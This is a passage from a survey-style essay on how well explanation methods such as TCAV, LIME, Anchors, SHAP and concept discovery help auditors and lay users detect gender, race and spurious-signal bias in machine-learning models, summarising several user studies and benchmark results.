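The result is somewhat less damaging for fairness audits than for medical ones. A radiologist may have no reason to think of hospital tags, but an auditor can start from the protected attributes listed in discrimination law. Even if she does not know which proxy a model uses, a CAV for "woman" can detect it if it is correlated with gender, as it did for the model that approves only engineers. She would still miss bias against a group missing from the list, or against a combination such as older women with headscarves.

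### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no hint. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

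Influential examples are the training images that most affect the model's error on a given case. Like prototypes, they explain a case by showing other cases. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No hint, normal model | No hint, reliant model | Hint, normal model | Hint, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
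| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, no explanation led people to reject the model that relied on the signal. With a hint, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, and only when the signal was visible. The hint alone did not help, since people who had it but saw only predictions rated the reliant model 4 and the normal one 3.

Even among people without a hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so people were more doubtful about the reliant model than the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital or bank might well still use a model with that rating.

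Influential training examples lowered the ratings of both models equally, and they can even make a defective model look better. Adebayo and colleagues measured how many of the most influential training images belonged to the same class as the explained image. A high share normally suggests a sensible model, but the share rose when the model relied on a planted signal.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

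In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether the model is reliant or normal. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

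The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{reliant}}, E_{\text{normal}}),$$

where the $E$ terms are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The loss would then be 1 bit, the same as for a coin flip, or 0. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. A single scale for every method is an advantage over Adebayo and colleagues' measures, which use visual similarity for heatmaps and significance tests for TCAV.

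The researchers added a small square, a stripe or random noise to simple pictures of shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each kind, using new images.

| Pictures | Signal | Heatmaps (%) | Influential examples (%) | Concept extraction (%) |
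|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

Every method beat chance. Concept extraction came last in five of the six comparisons, and heatmaps came last in the other. The heatmaps were made with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods whose output people had read no better than chance in the captions test.

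The low scores for concept extraction are not evidence against TCAV. Cardozo and colleagues used CME, which predicts from a network's activations which concepts an image contains, whereas TCAV measures how a concept affects a class score. As the linear classifiers for sex showed, a network can encode a concept that it hardly uses. CME also produces only a few values per image, while a heatmap has one for every pixel, so the classifier had far fewer inputs.

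A further comparison in the paper suggests that the classifier detected more than a highlighted signal. Cardozo and colleagues made an artificial "ideal" heatmap that marks the stripe whenever the model should be using it. For clean pictures from classes unrelated to the stripe, this ideal map is the same for both kinds of model, and the classifier was right only 49.2% of the time. With real heatmaps for the same kind of picture in 3dshapes, its accuracy was at least 98.4% for all three signals, so it must have picked up some other trace of how the models were trained. Cardozo and colleagues think that learning the signal may change how a network processes unrelated classes, though the trace could also be a side effect of training on different pictures.

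An auditor cannot easily use this information. The classifier had already seen 70 models with the signal it had to detect, so the signal was unknown only to an imagined human reader. To detect gender bias this way, an auditor would have to train dozens of models with and without it, so she would already have to suspect it. Still, the experiment gives a reason to develop better ways of reading heatmaps, and it weakens the claim that they contain no trace of a hidden bias.

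### Concepts taken from the network's activations

Automatic concept discovery is meant to work without the auditor first suspecting a particular bias. ACE, an early method, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on each group. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether its segmentation step could isolate the signals they had planted. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

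Vitry and colleagues look for concepts in the activations instead. They take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut them into patches and record each patch's activations in a row of a matrix $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. No entry is negative, so every patch is a sum of concepts, and one concept can't cancel another. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for photographs.

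To decide which of the ten is the biased one, they study the network's mistakes. Suppose a network tells waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. A waterbird it mistakes for a landbird still has the body of a waterbird, so it probably lacks water behind it. A landbird it mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it. Correcting the first kind of error should add the water concept, and correcting the second should remove it.

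The method applies this correction to the activations and leaves the network's weights alone. If $a$ is the vector of activations for a misclassified image and $L$ is the loss measured against the true label, the corrected vector is

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $d$ is the step size. The method then recalculates which concepts are present. Let $p$ be the share of images in which a concept is active before the step and $p'$ the share after it. The concept's bias score is

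$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(p'_{\text{missed}} - p_{\text{missed}}) + (p_{\text{mistaken}} - p'_{\text{mistaken}})\bigr].$$

Suppose the network misses 20 waterbirds, and the water concept is active in 2 of them before the step and 16 after. It also mistakes 10 landbirds for waterbirds, and the concept is active in 9 of those before the step and 3 after. The score is the average of the rise in the first group (0.7) and the fall in the second (0.6), or 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept that scores above 0.55. A "beak" concept that rises from 16 to 18 of the missed waterbirds and falls from 4 to 3 of the mistaken landbirds scores 0.1.

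The method requires true labels but no labels for background, sex or race. In fairness work, the true labels may themselves be biased. If a company trains a hiring model on past decisions that discriminated against women, and the model repeats the discrimination, its predictions match the labels and don't count as errors. The method would be better suited to a task such as diagnosis, where someone can establish the right answer independently. It also needs enough errors to study. For models that make few, Vitry and colleagues suggest using deliberately difficult test images.

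### Coloured digits and waterbirds

The first test used handwritten digits, and each digit had its own colour in 95% of the training images. The decomposition regularly produced a concept close to the direction for colour. Across three sets of audit images, the flagged concepts had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 with the planted colours, compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for other pairs of concepts and colours.

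When Vitry and colleagues trained networks on randomly coloured digits, the method still flagged one or two concepts on average. Their correlations with colour were only 0.03 to 0.04, so they were false alarms. An auditor who does not know the bias could not check that correlation and might spend time trying to interpret them.

The method also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose planted colour was grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treated grey as the default and did not encode it strongly. Similarly, a network that treats male faces as the default might have a concept for women but none for men, and the method could then overlook a bias in the class that favours men.

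In the Waterbirds training set, the background matched the bird in 95% of images. The method reliably found concepts made mostly of background. For concepts with scores above 0.55, the most typical patches averaged more than 80% background pixels. The method found some backgrounds less consistently, and a concept for coastlines appeared in only about a fifth of the training runs.

Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts from the network's activations as it made predictions. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the network was using the flagged concepts. On the coloured digits, however, removal lowered accuracy in the worst group from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit images. Vitry and colleagues think that the colour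 concepts also carried information about the shapes of the digits, which was lost when the concepts were removed.

### Recognising a concept as gender

Vitry and colleagues used an image-labelling model to describe the patches, so that they did not have to rely on their own judgement. For Waterbirds, it returned words such as "bamboo" and "wave", which describe the backgrounds. For the CelebA blond-hair classifier, where the planted signal was gender, it returned "human hair", "lip gloss", "eyelash" and "forehead", none of which names gender directly.

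None of these words is "woman" or "man". A method that works with small patches splits gender into separate concepts, some of them ambiguous, such as a hair concept that could represent length or colour. One of the concepts more clearly linked to gender was the colour and darkness of the background, which had a correlation of 0.32 with the label for men. An auditor who saw patches of dark background would probably think of lighting or photography before gender. Vitry and colleagues consider methods that work at several scales as a possible remedy.

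People may not object to a discovered concept even when they see it. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), most of the 59 participants were indifferent to whether a simulated AI relied on an irrelevant background. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) found that people shown automatically discovered concepts did worse than chance at judging which attributes mattered. In medicine, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* notes that an unusual concept can be a valid but rare clinical sign, so experts often have to inspect it.

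### Discovered associations in words

Describing the images in words before looking for a bias avoids part of this problem. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this for models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts short phrases such as "Asian woman" or "black shirt". For each phrase $e$, SPELUNKA computes

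$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

the share of top-ranked images whose captions include the phrase minus the share in the whole collection.

Given the query "person" and face images from the FairFace collection, the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. On another collection of faces, the figures were 16.8, 11.9 and 6.0. Nobody had to suspect a bias towards Asian faces in advance, and anyone can recognise the result as a social one. Parent and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether the bias is harmful, since that depends on how the model is used.

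The captioning model may itself be biased. Parent and colleagues show that if it mentions a phrase in a share $\alpha$ of the images where it applies, and wrongly in a share $\beta$ of the others, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

The direction is therefore correct as long as the captions are better than chance and equally accurate for top-ranked and other images, but the size can be badly wrong. Suppose a model over-represents two groups by 20 percentage points each, and the captions mention the first group in 90% of its pictures and the second in 20%, with no false mentions. The observed differences are 18 points and 4 points. Parent and colleagues generally display only differences above 5 points, so the second group would be omitted.

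This could matter in practice because captions often leave out what their writers consider ordinary. Parent and colleagues checked 15 associations on the second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction in both collections. None of the 15 referred to a white or Black person. The models may have treated those groups evenly, or the captions may seldom have mentioned them.

SPELUNKA identifies social concepts more clearly than the other discovery methods, but it doesn't explain how a model works. Like a fairness gap, it measures a difference in outcomes, but it uses machine-written captions in place of group labels. If Asian women rank higher for "person", the ranking might depend on their faces or on the lighting in their photographs. An auditor with access to the network's activations could then collect pictures of the concept SPELUNKA identified and run TCAV.

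Auditors can also find candidate concepts by searching the training data. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an image's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. A vision-language model then gives each concept a short description. For each class, ConceptScope separates the concepts needed to recognise it from those that merely accompany it, and flags the accompanying ones that are unusually strong. For example, it can show that about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches. A model trained on those images might not rely on the beach, so the auditor still has to test the model.

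ConceptScope's way of separating concepts could hide a social bias. It measures how far the confidence of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, falls when a concept in the image is covered, and how much confidence remains when only the concept is visible. ConceptScope treats concepts that score high on these checks as essential to the class and does not consider them possible biases. This is reasonable for a turtle's shell. But if CLIP associates nurses with women, covering a woman's face could lower its confidence in "nurse", and ConceptScope could then classify a female face as essential to the class.

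## Studies of people using the explanations

Most explanations need more interpretation than a caption phrase such as "Asian woman", and readers can misunderstand even an accurate one. Researchers have therefore tested what people learn from explanations, often by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. Someone who can do this has learned something true about the model but may still miss unfairness in it, so the test is incomplete for a fairness audit. For example, a person who has learned that a model approves only engineers can predict every decision without noticing that it approves men and women at different rates.

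### Students who could decline to answer

In the paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict the outputs of several models. On tabular data, each student looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new people. They predicted ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Each student used Anchors on either the income data or the rearrest data and LIME on the other, so each figure below comes from about half the students.

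Students could answer "I don't know", and the researchers told them to make a prediction only when they were very confident. Precision here is the share of those predictions that were correct. Perceived coverage is the share of cases for which students made a prediction.

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision, Anchors (%) | Precision, LIME (%) | Perceived coverage, Anchors (%) | Perceived coverage, LIME (%) |
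|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One | 100.0 | 68.3 | 43.1 | 89.2 |
| Income | Two | 87.4 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 78.5 |
| Rearrest | One | 97.8 | 98.1 | 24.6 | 55.4 |
| Rearrest | Two | 95.8 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 63.1 |

The widest gap in the table came after one explanation on the income data, when students with Anchors made no mistakes but answered fewer than half the cases, while students with LIME answered nearly all of them and got almost a third wrong. On the rearrest data the two methods tied after one explanation, and on the income data LIME was slightly ahead after two. The better argument for Anchors is that precision never fell below 87%, while with LIME it ranged from 68% to 98%. Students were also faster with Anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction compared with 28.5 for LIME after one explanation on the income data.

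LIME could make students overconfident. When they predicted how a system would answer questions about a photograph, LIME raised the share of questions they attempted from 39.8% to 71.5%, but the share of their predictions that were correct fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With Anchors, 93.0% of their predictions were correct.

In the simulations, an average anchor on the income data applied to about a tenth of cases, yet the students with Anchors answered 43.1% of cases correctly. They must have used more than the rule itself, probably including the ten predictions they had seen earlier. Before any explanation, students had answered 79.6% of the income cases with a precision of only 54.8%, so part of the benefit of Anchors seems to be that people stopped answering when they had little evidence.

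### Forced answers and balanced cases

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) did not let participants decline to make a prediction. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The students used LIME, Anchors, prototypes or one of two other methods to help them predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated income from census records.

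There were two kinds of test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the copy, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it. Because students had already seen the examples, any systematic improvement comes from the explanations.

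Hase and Bansal also balanced the forward test so that the model was right on half the cases and wrong on the other half. Otherwise, people can score well by knowing the subject and ignoring the model. The income model was 83.5% accurate, so a student who always knew a person's true income would have predicted its output correctly 83.5% of the time on ordinary data, but only 50% of the time on balanced data. Balancing is valuable for fairness work because an auditor needs to anticipate the errors a model makes about one group.

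The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |

Only the changes for LIME on the income data (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032) were statistically significant. The income results do not establish that LIME beat Anchors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 20.1 points for LIME and from −3.6 to 13.6 for Anchors, and the difference between the two averages is about the size of its own standard error. Including the two other methods, there are twenty such estimates, so about one would be expected to be significant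 at the 5% level even if no explanation had any effect.

Hase and Bansal's result for prototypes is limited because they tested similar cases only with feature attribution scores attached. For the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", the explanation showed another lukewarm review, with scores marking "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two similar. Students therefore did not have to guess which trait counted. The prototype network also explained only its own predictions, as ProtoPNet does.

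Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings showed no sign of predicting whether the students would answer correctly. On the income data, each extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Users' preferences are therefore weak evidence for a method, and this applies to the preference for Anchors that 21 of the 26 students expressed in the earlier study. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which uninformative explanations did harm. People who received them became worse at predicting an image classifier's output than people who received no explanations.

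### Why the two studies disagree

One item from Hase and Bansal's test shows how the two studies' designs favour different methods. A model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered copy began "A teary film" and changed two other words, so the anchor no longer applied and a careful reader had no basis for a prediction. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, that reader would have answered "I don't know" without lowering their precision, but Hase and Bansal required a guess. The model classified the altered copy as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were right.

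The earlier study's results can be converted, very roughly, to the later study's rules by supposing that students who answered "I don't know" had been forced to guess and were right half the time. With one anchor on the income data, students would then have got right the 43.1% they answered and half of the remaining 56.9%, or about 72% in total. The other figures can be converted in the same way.

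| Data | Explanations seen | Accuracy with forced guesses, Anchors (%) | Accuracy with forced guesses, LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One | 72 | 66 |
| Income | Two | 73 | 81 |
| Rearrest | One | 62 | 77 |
| Rearrest | Two | 71 | 64 |

The 32-point gap in precision becomes a gap of about 5 points in accuracy, and LIME leads in two of the four rows. The two studies are therefore quite compatible. Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether a method is credited for leading people to withhold judgement.

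Which measure is better depends on what the auditor will do with her answer. If she can set uncertain cases aside and query the model about them, she wants high precision with low coverage, because a confident mistake would mislead her. But a complaint of discrimination usually involves a counterfactual question, such as whether the bank would have approved a woman if she had been a man. An anchor with the condition "sex = female" doesn't answer that question, because the rule doesn't cover men. Hase and Bansal's altered inputs are closer to it, and the estimates for Anchors and LIME on those inputs were almost the same.

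### Noticing a bias and feeling that a model is unfair

None of these students had to judge whether a model was fair. Asking people directly creates a new difficulty, because they may call a model unfair for reasons unrelated to any bias. The explanation may confuse them, or the decision may seem harsh. To separate these reactions from the detection of a real bias, researchers have to explain both a biased model and a fair one in the same way. If $B_E$ is the average bias that people perceive with explanation $E$, the useful quantity is

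$$\Delta_E = B_E(\text{biased model}) - B_E(\text{fair model}).$$

Suppose people rate bias from 0 to 10. With a bar chart, they rate the biased model 8 and the fair one 7, and with a rule, they rate them 6 and 2. The bar chart makes people more suspicious of both models, but the rule better helps them tell the two apart. A study that included only the biased model would rank the bar chart higher. The 200-person test of dog classifiers compared normal and defective models, but its planted signals were unrelated to demographic groups.

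### A loan model biased by sex

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared explanations of a biased loan model. They trained the model on census income records, using age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Most of the 438 participants were not machine learning experts, and each saw one of six displays.

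Two of the displays came from SHAP. The force plot puts every feature's contribution on a single bar, and the waterfall plot stacks the contributions as separate arrows. LIME and ELI5 also show a contribution for each feature. Anchors shows a rule with examples, and ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the model's output changes as one feature varies.

All participants saw the same seven scenarios, whichever display they had. In one, a man and a woman matched on every feature except sex, and the model approved one and refused the other, so everyone had direct evidence that the model uses sex.

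After each scenario, participants answered questions about the model's decision, the most important feature and the direction in which features pushed the result. Their comprehension score was the number of correct answers. Their perceived bias score was higher if they thought the model included potentially discriminating factors. It was also higher if they disagreed that the model was fair, used all the features it should or used no unnecessary ones. Participants also rated their trust in the model.

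| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

Kaufman and colleagues' experiment compares ways of displaying explanations. They standardised the order of the features and the size of their contributions to match SHAP's, so that only the visual design would differ. People in the LIME group in effect saw SHAP's results in LIME's format. Feature attribution appears to do far better than Anchors at exposing bias, but the experiment can't show whether LIME's own calculation would have given sex a large or a small score.

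How an explanation is displayed can affect perceived bias. The SHAP force plot and waterfall plot contain the same numbers, but perceived bias was 15.0 with the force plot and 12.6 with the waterfall plot. That difference of 2.4 is more than three times the difference between the waterfall plot and Anchors.

The comprehension questions also suit some displays better than others. A bar chart shows the most important feature and the direction of each effect, but an anchor shows neither. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not designed to convey feature importance, and the same is true of Anchors. A fairer question for Anchors would have been whether the rule applies to another applicant, which its users judged well in the earlier study.

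The score for perceived bias also covers more than perceived discrimination. Someone who thinks a lender should consider credit history will disagree that the model uses all the features it should, and this raises the score even if they have not thought about discrimination.

### From comprehension to lower trust

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (the correlation was −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two quantities passes through a third. They fitted two linear relationships, which can be written as

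$$\text{bias} = a_0 + 0.27\,\text{comprehension}, \qquad \text{trust} = b_0 + 0.05\,\text{comprehension} - 2.35\,\text{bias}.$$

Ten more points of comprehension were associated with 2.7 more points of perceived bias, which were in turn associated with 6.3 fewer points of trust. The direct effect of the same ten points of comprehension on trust was only +0.5 and was not statistically significant, so comprehension itself did not seem to lower people's trust in the model.

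Lower trust is the right response to a model this skewed. A bank or regulator that judged explanations by how much trust they create would therefore prefer the worst ones, such as ceteris-paribus profiles, which produced the most trust and the least perceived bias in the table.

A weakness of the analysis is that all three scores come from the same people in the same session. Anyone who dislikes automated lending will probably report both more bias and less trust, and this alone would produce part of the −2.35. Self-interest also had a large influence. Kaufman and colleagues had everyone judge the same biased model, and compared people who expected it to give them a loan, or who agreed that it should refuse them, with everyone else. The first group's trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher, and they perceived much less bias (a difference of 0.98).

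### Changing the model and changing the display

Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments to test cause and effect, and report differences in standard deviations. In one, they added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles, which appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. Comprehension rose by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. This supports the first link in the chain, although people saw only the biased model.

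The experiment most useful to an auditor compared the biased model with a fair one. Kaufman and colleagues trained the fair model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. They explained both models with the same display, combining elements that had worked well before. Perceived bias was 0.33 lower for the fair model and trust was 0.44 higher, so people responded to a real difference in fairness.

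However, the response was modest. If the scores were normally distributed, a difference of 0.33 would mean that a random viewer of the biased model had a 59% chance of reporting more bias than a random viewer of the fair one, compared with 50% by chance alone. Some people considered even the fair model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that seeing a sex column may have primed people to expect bias, since gender bias in AI is widely known. A proxy such as a career break would not prime people this way, so an experiment with one would be a harder and more realistic test.

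The remaining experiment showed everyone the biased model but varied the display. One version was as simple as possible, and the other added ceteris-paribus plots that appeared on mouse hover. The more complicated version lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, but barely changed comprehension. Changing the display thus reduced perceived bias nearly as much as replacing the biased model with a fair one. A lender could use this to make a biased model seem less biased without hiding or falsifying any number.

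The comparison of fair and biased models used only the combined display, so its results don't give a separate $\Delta_E$ for Anchors, LIME and SHAP. People perceived less bias with Anchors, but they might also have perceived less with Anchors in a fair model. The study therefore doesn't show which of the original tools best helps people tell fair models from biased ones.

### Fairness judgements from similar cases

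Explanations by similar cases, which are closely related to prototypes, tend to make decisions seem less fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) presented participants with fictional, unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. In one example, an insurer denied Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation described Claire, a customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year. Other explanations gave the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the decision, or statistics for people in the same demographic categories.

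When 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to most of their judgements. Another 65 people compared all four styles for the same applicant, and they rated the process as less fair when the explanation used similar cases. This difference was most consistent in comparison with explanations that listed possible changes. In interviews with 19 people, some objected to the idea of judging a person by what somebody else had done.

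These ratings can't measure whether people detect bias, because no model made the decisions and there was no bias to detect. They show that people dislike being compared with one other customer, which is a reasonable objection to a decision procedure. But a real model may not work by comparing an applicant with Claire, so the explanation can make the model look arbitrary in a way it isn't, or draw attention away from a bias it does have.

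In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a real model. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with race among the inputs. They trained a second model on data processed to reduce racial bias, and the weight on race fell from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of 160 online workers saw six predictions from one of the models, with one style of explanation, and rated how fair each prediction was. In two of the six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction.

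People rated the model trained on processed data as fairer, and they rated the race-dependent cases as less fair than the others. Both differences were statistically significant, so on average their judgements followed a real bias. The style of explanation affected how clearly they separated the race-dependent cases from the rest. A list of each feature's weight, a feature attribution for the whole model, was the least effective. It was the same for every defendant, so readers had to work out whether race had decided a particular case. Explanations of possible changes did better (p = .02), since they could show directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Explanations using similar cases also seemed to do better than the list of weights, though the evidence was weaker (p = .07).

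The result for similar cases may not mean that people noticed race. The explanation gave the percentage of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome. All the race-dependent cases lay close to the model's decision boundary, where that percentage is often near 50%. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom just over half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but it applies equally to borderline cases in which race played no part. To find out whether people had noticed race, the researchers would have needed borderline cases that did not depend on it.

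Case-based explanations also received the lowest fairness ratings overall, though the difference from the list of weights was only marginally significant (p = .06). Together with the results of Binns and colleagues, this suggests that people generally dislike the format. A bank's customers might complain more if it explained refusals with similar cases, but the number of complaints would be a poor measure of discrimination.

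People can also notice a bias without objecting to it. About a third of the participants considered using race to predict crime fair or at least neutral. They did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one, even when the explanation showed that race was the deciding factor. Fairness ratings reflect both what people have learned about a model and what they think it should do. An auditor who wants to know only whether people saw the bias should ask them a factual question, such as whether changing a person's race would change the decision.

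### Recent studies of concept explanations

Studies of concept explanations from 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined whether the explanations help people make decisions, not whether they expose bias against a group. Several use concept bottleneck models. Unlike the networks that auditors test with TCAV, these models first predict which human-named concepts an input contains, then calculate their output from those concepts alone.

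In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 705 people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two sparrow species. The model was right on eight of every ten items. On the emails, people's accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's prediction alone and 83% with both the prediction and the concepts. On the sparrows, the figures were 73%, 79% and 82%. The gain from adding concepts to the prediction was not statistically significant in either task.

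The results for emails that the model misclassified are more relevant to an audit. People who saw concepts such as "time pressure" were right on 68% of these emails, against 55% for people who saw only the prediction. The concepts apparently helped them recognise when the model was wrong. The sparrow task showed no significant difference of this kind. Some participants could also correct a concept and watch the prediction change, but about a third never did. If a hiring model had a concept for gender, people could easily test whether the model uses it by switching it, provided they think to try.

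Concept explanations can also lead people to agree with a model without judging more accurately. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology on images of skin disease and 104 other people on blackjack. Concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Being able to change concepts often increased people's trust, which was sometimes misplaced. Such agreement would be harmful in an audit, because a reviewer who adopts the model's reasoning is less likely to question its treatment of a group.

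Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people to find out what a biased model used. Those who simply compared inputs and predictions did better than those who saw concept explanations. Altered images that changed the prediction worked about as well overall as comparing inputs and predictions, and better for some attributes.

People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from concepts they can see clearly. In the experiment by Müller and Klausing, a simulated AI judged whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five shared a feature with the original image, this suggested that the AI relied on that feature. An instruction video had warned participants that an explanation too similar to the original raised doubts about how well the AI would handle other images.

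People rated the AI an average of 60.1 out of 100 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same in all five images and 48.5 when it varied. This makes sense because distance affects the danger. The background should have had the opposite effect, but the average ratings were 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred a varied background, while 14 preferred a constant one. When the distance varied, people on average gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they gave the AI credit for relying on the background instead of the distance.

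Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have considered only whether a feature matters for danger, not whether the AI was using it, and so ignored the background as irrelevant. The same habit could affect a reviewer who is shown five past employees, all men, to explain a hiring decision. If she focuses on their qualifications because those are what ought to matter, she could overlook the absence of women.

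## What the methods have found in existing models

Researchers who plant a bias in a model can check explanations against it. When an explanation of an ordinary model points to gender or race, other evidence is needed to tell whether the bias is real or the explanation is wrong. The most convincing evidence comes from changing the input or the network and seeing whether the output changes. Error rates for each group and agreement with a different method also help.

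### Gender and race in two ImageNet networks

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues applied it to two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others confirmed the researchers' suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender and race, even though neither was among the class labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The race signal grew stronger towards the final layers, which influence the output most directly.

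The apron result means that for most apron photographs, a small push along the "female" direction raises the "apron" score. It doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether the networks ever fail to recognise an apron on a man. The direction may also represent kitchens or clothing that often appear in photographs of women. Kim and colleagues report no outside check of this result, but an auditor could compare how often the networks recognise aprons on men and on women.

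The ping-pong result has more support because two methods agree on it. Kim and colleagues present it as quantitative confirmation of Stock and Cisse (2017), who had found a strong correlation between ping-pong balls and a particular race. But if people of one race appear in most training photographs of ping-pong, both methods could pick up that correlation even if it rarely affects the model's decisions.

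The same paper has a medical example that shows why a confirmation needs careful checking. A network graded an eye disease from 0 (none) to 4. TCAV gave a fairly high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher levels, and the network often misgraded level 1 as level 2. Kim and colleagues regard the two findings as consistent. Both suggest that the network confuses the levels, but a high TCAV score means that aneurysms raise the network's score for level 1, which on its own would make it more likely to grade a picture as level 1, not level 2.

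### A rule about rearrest

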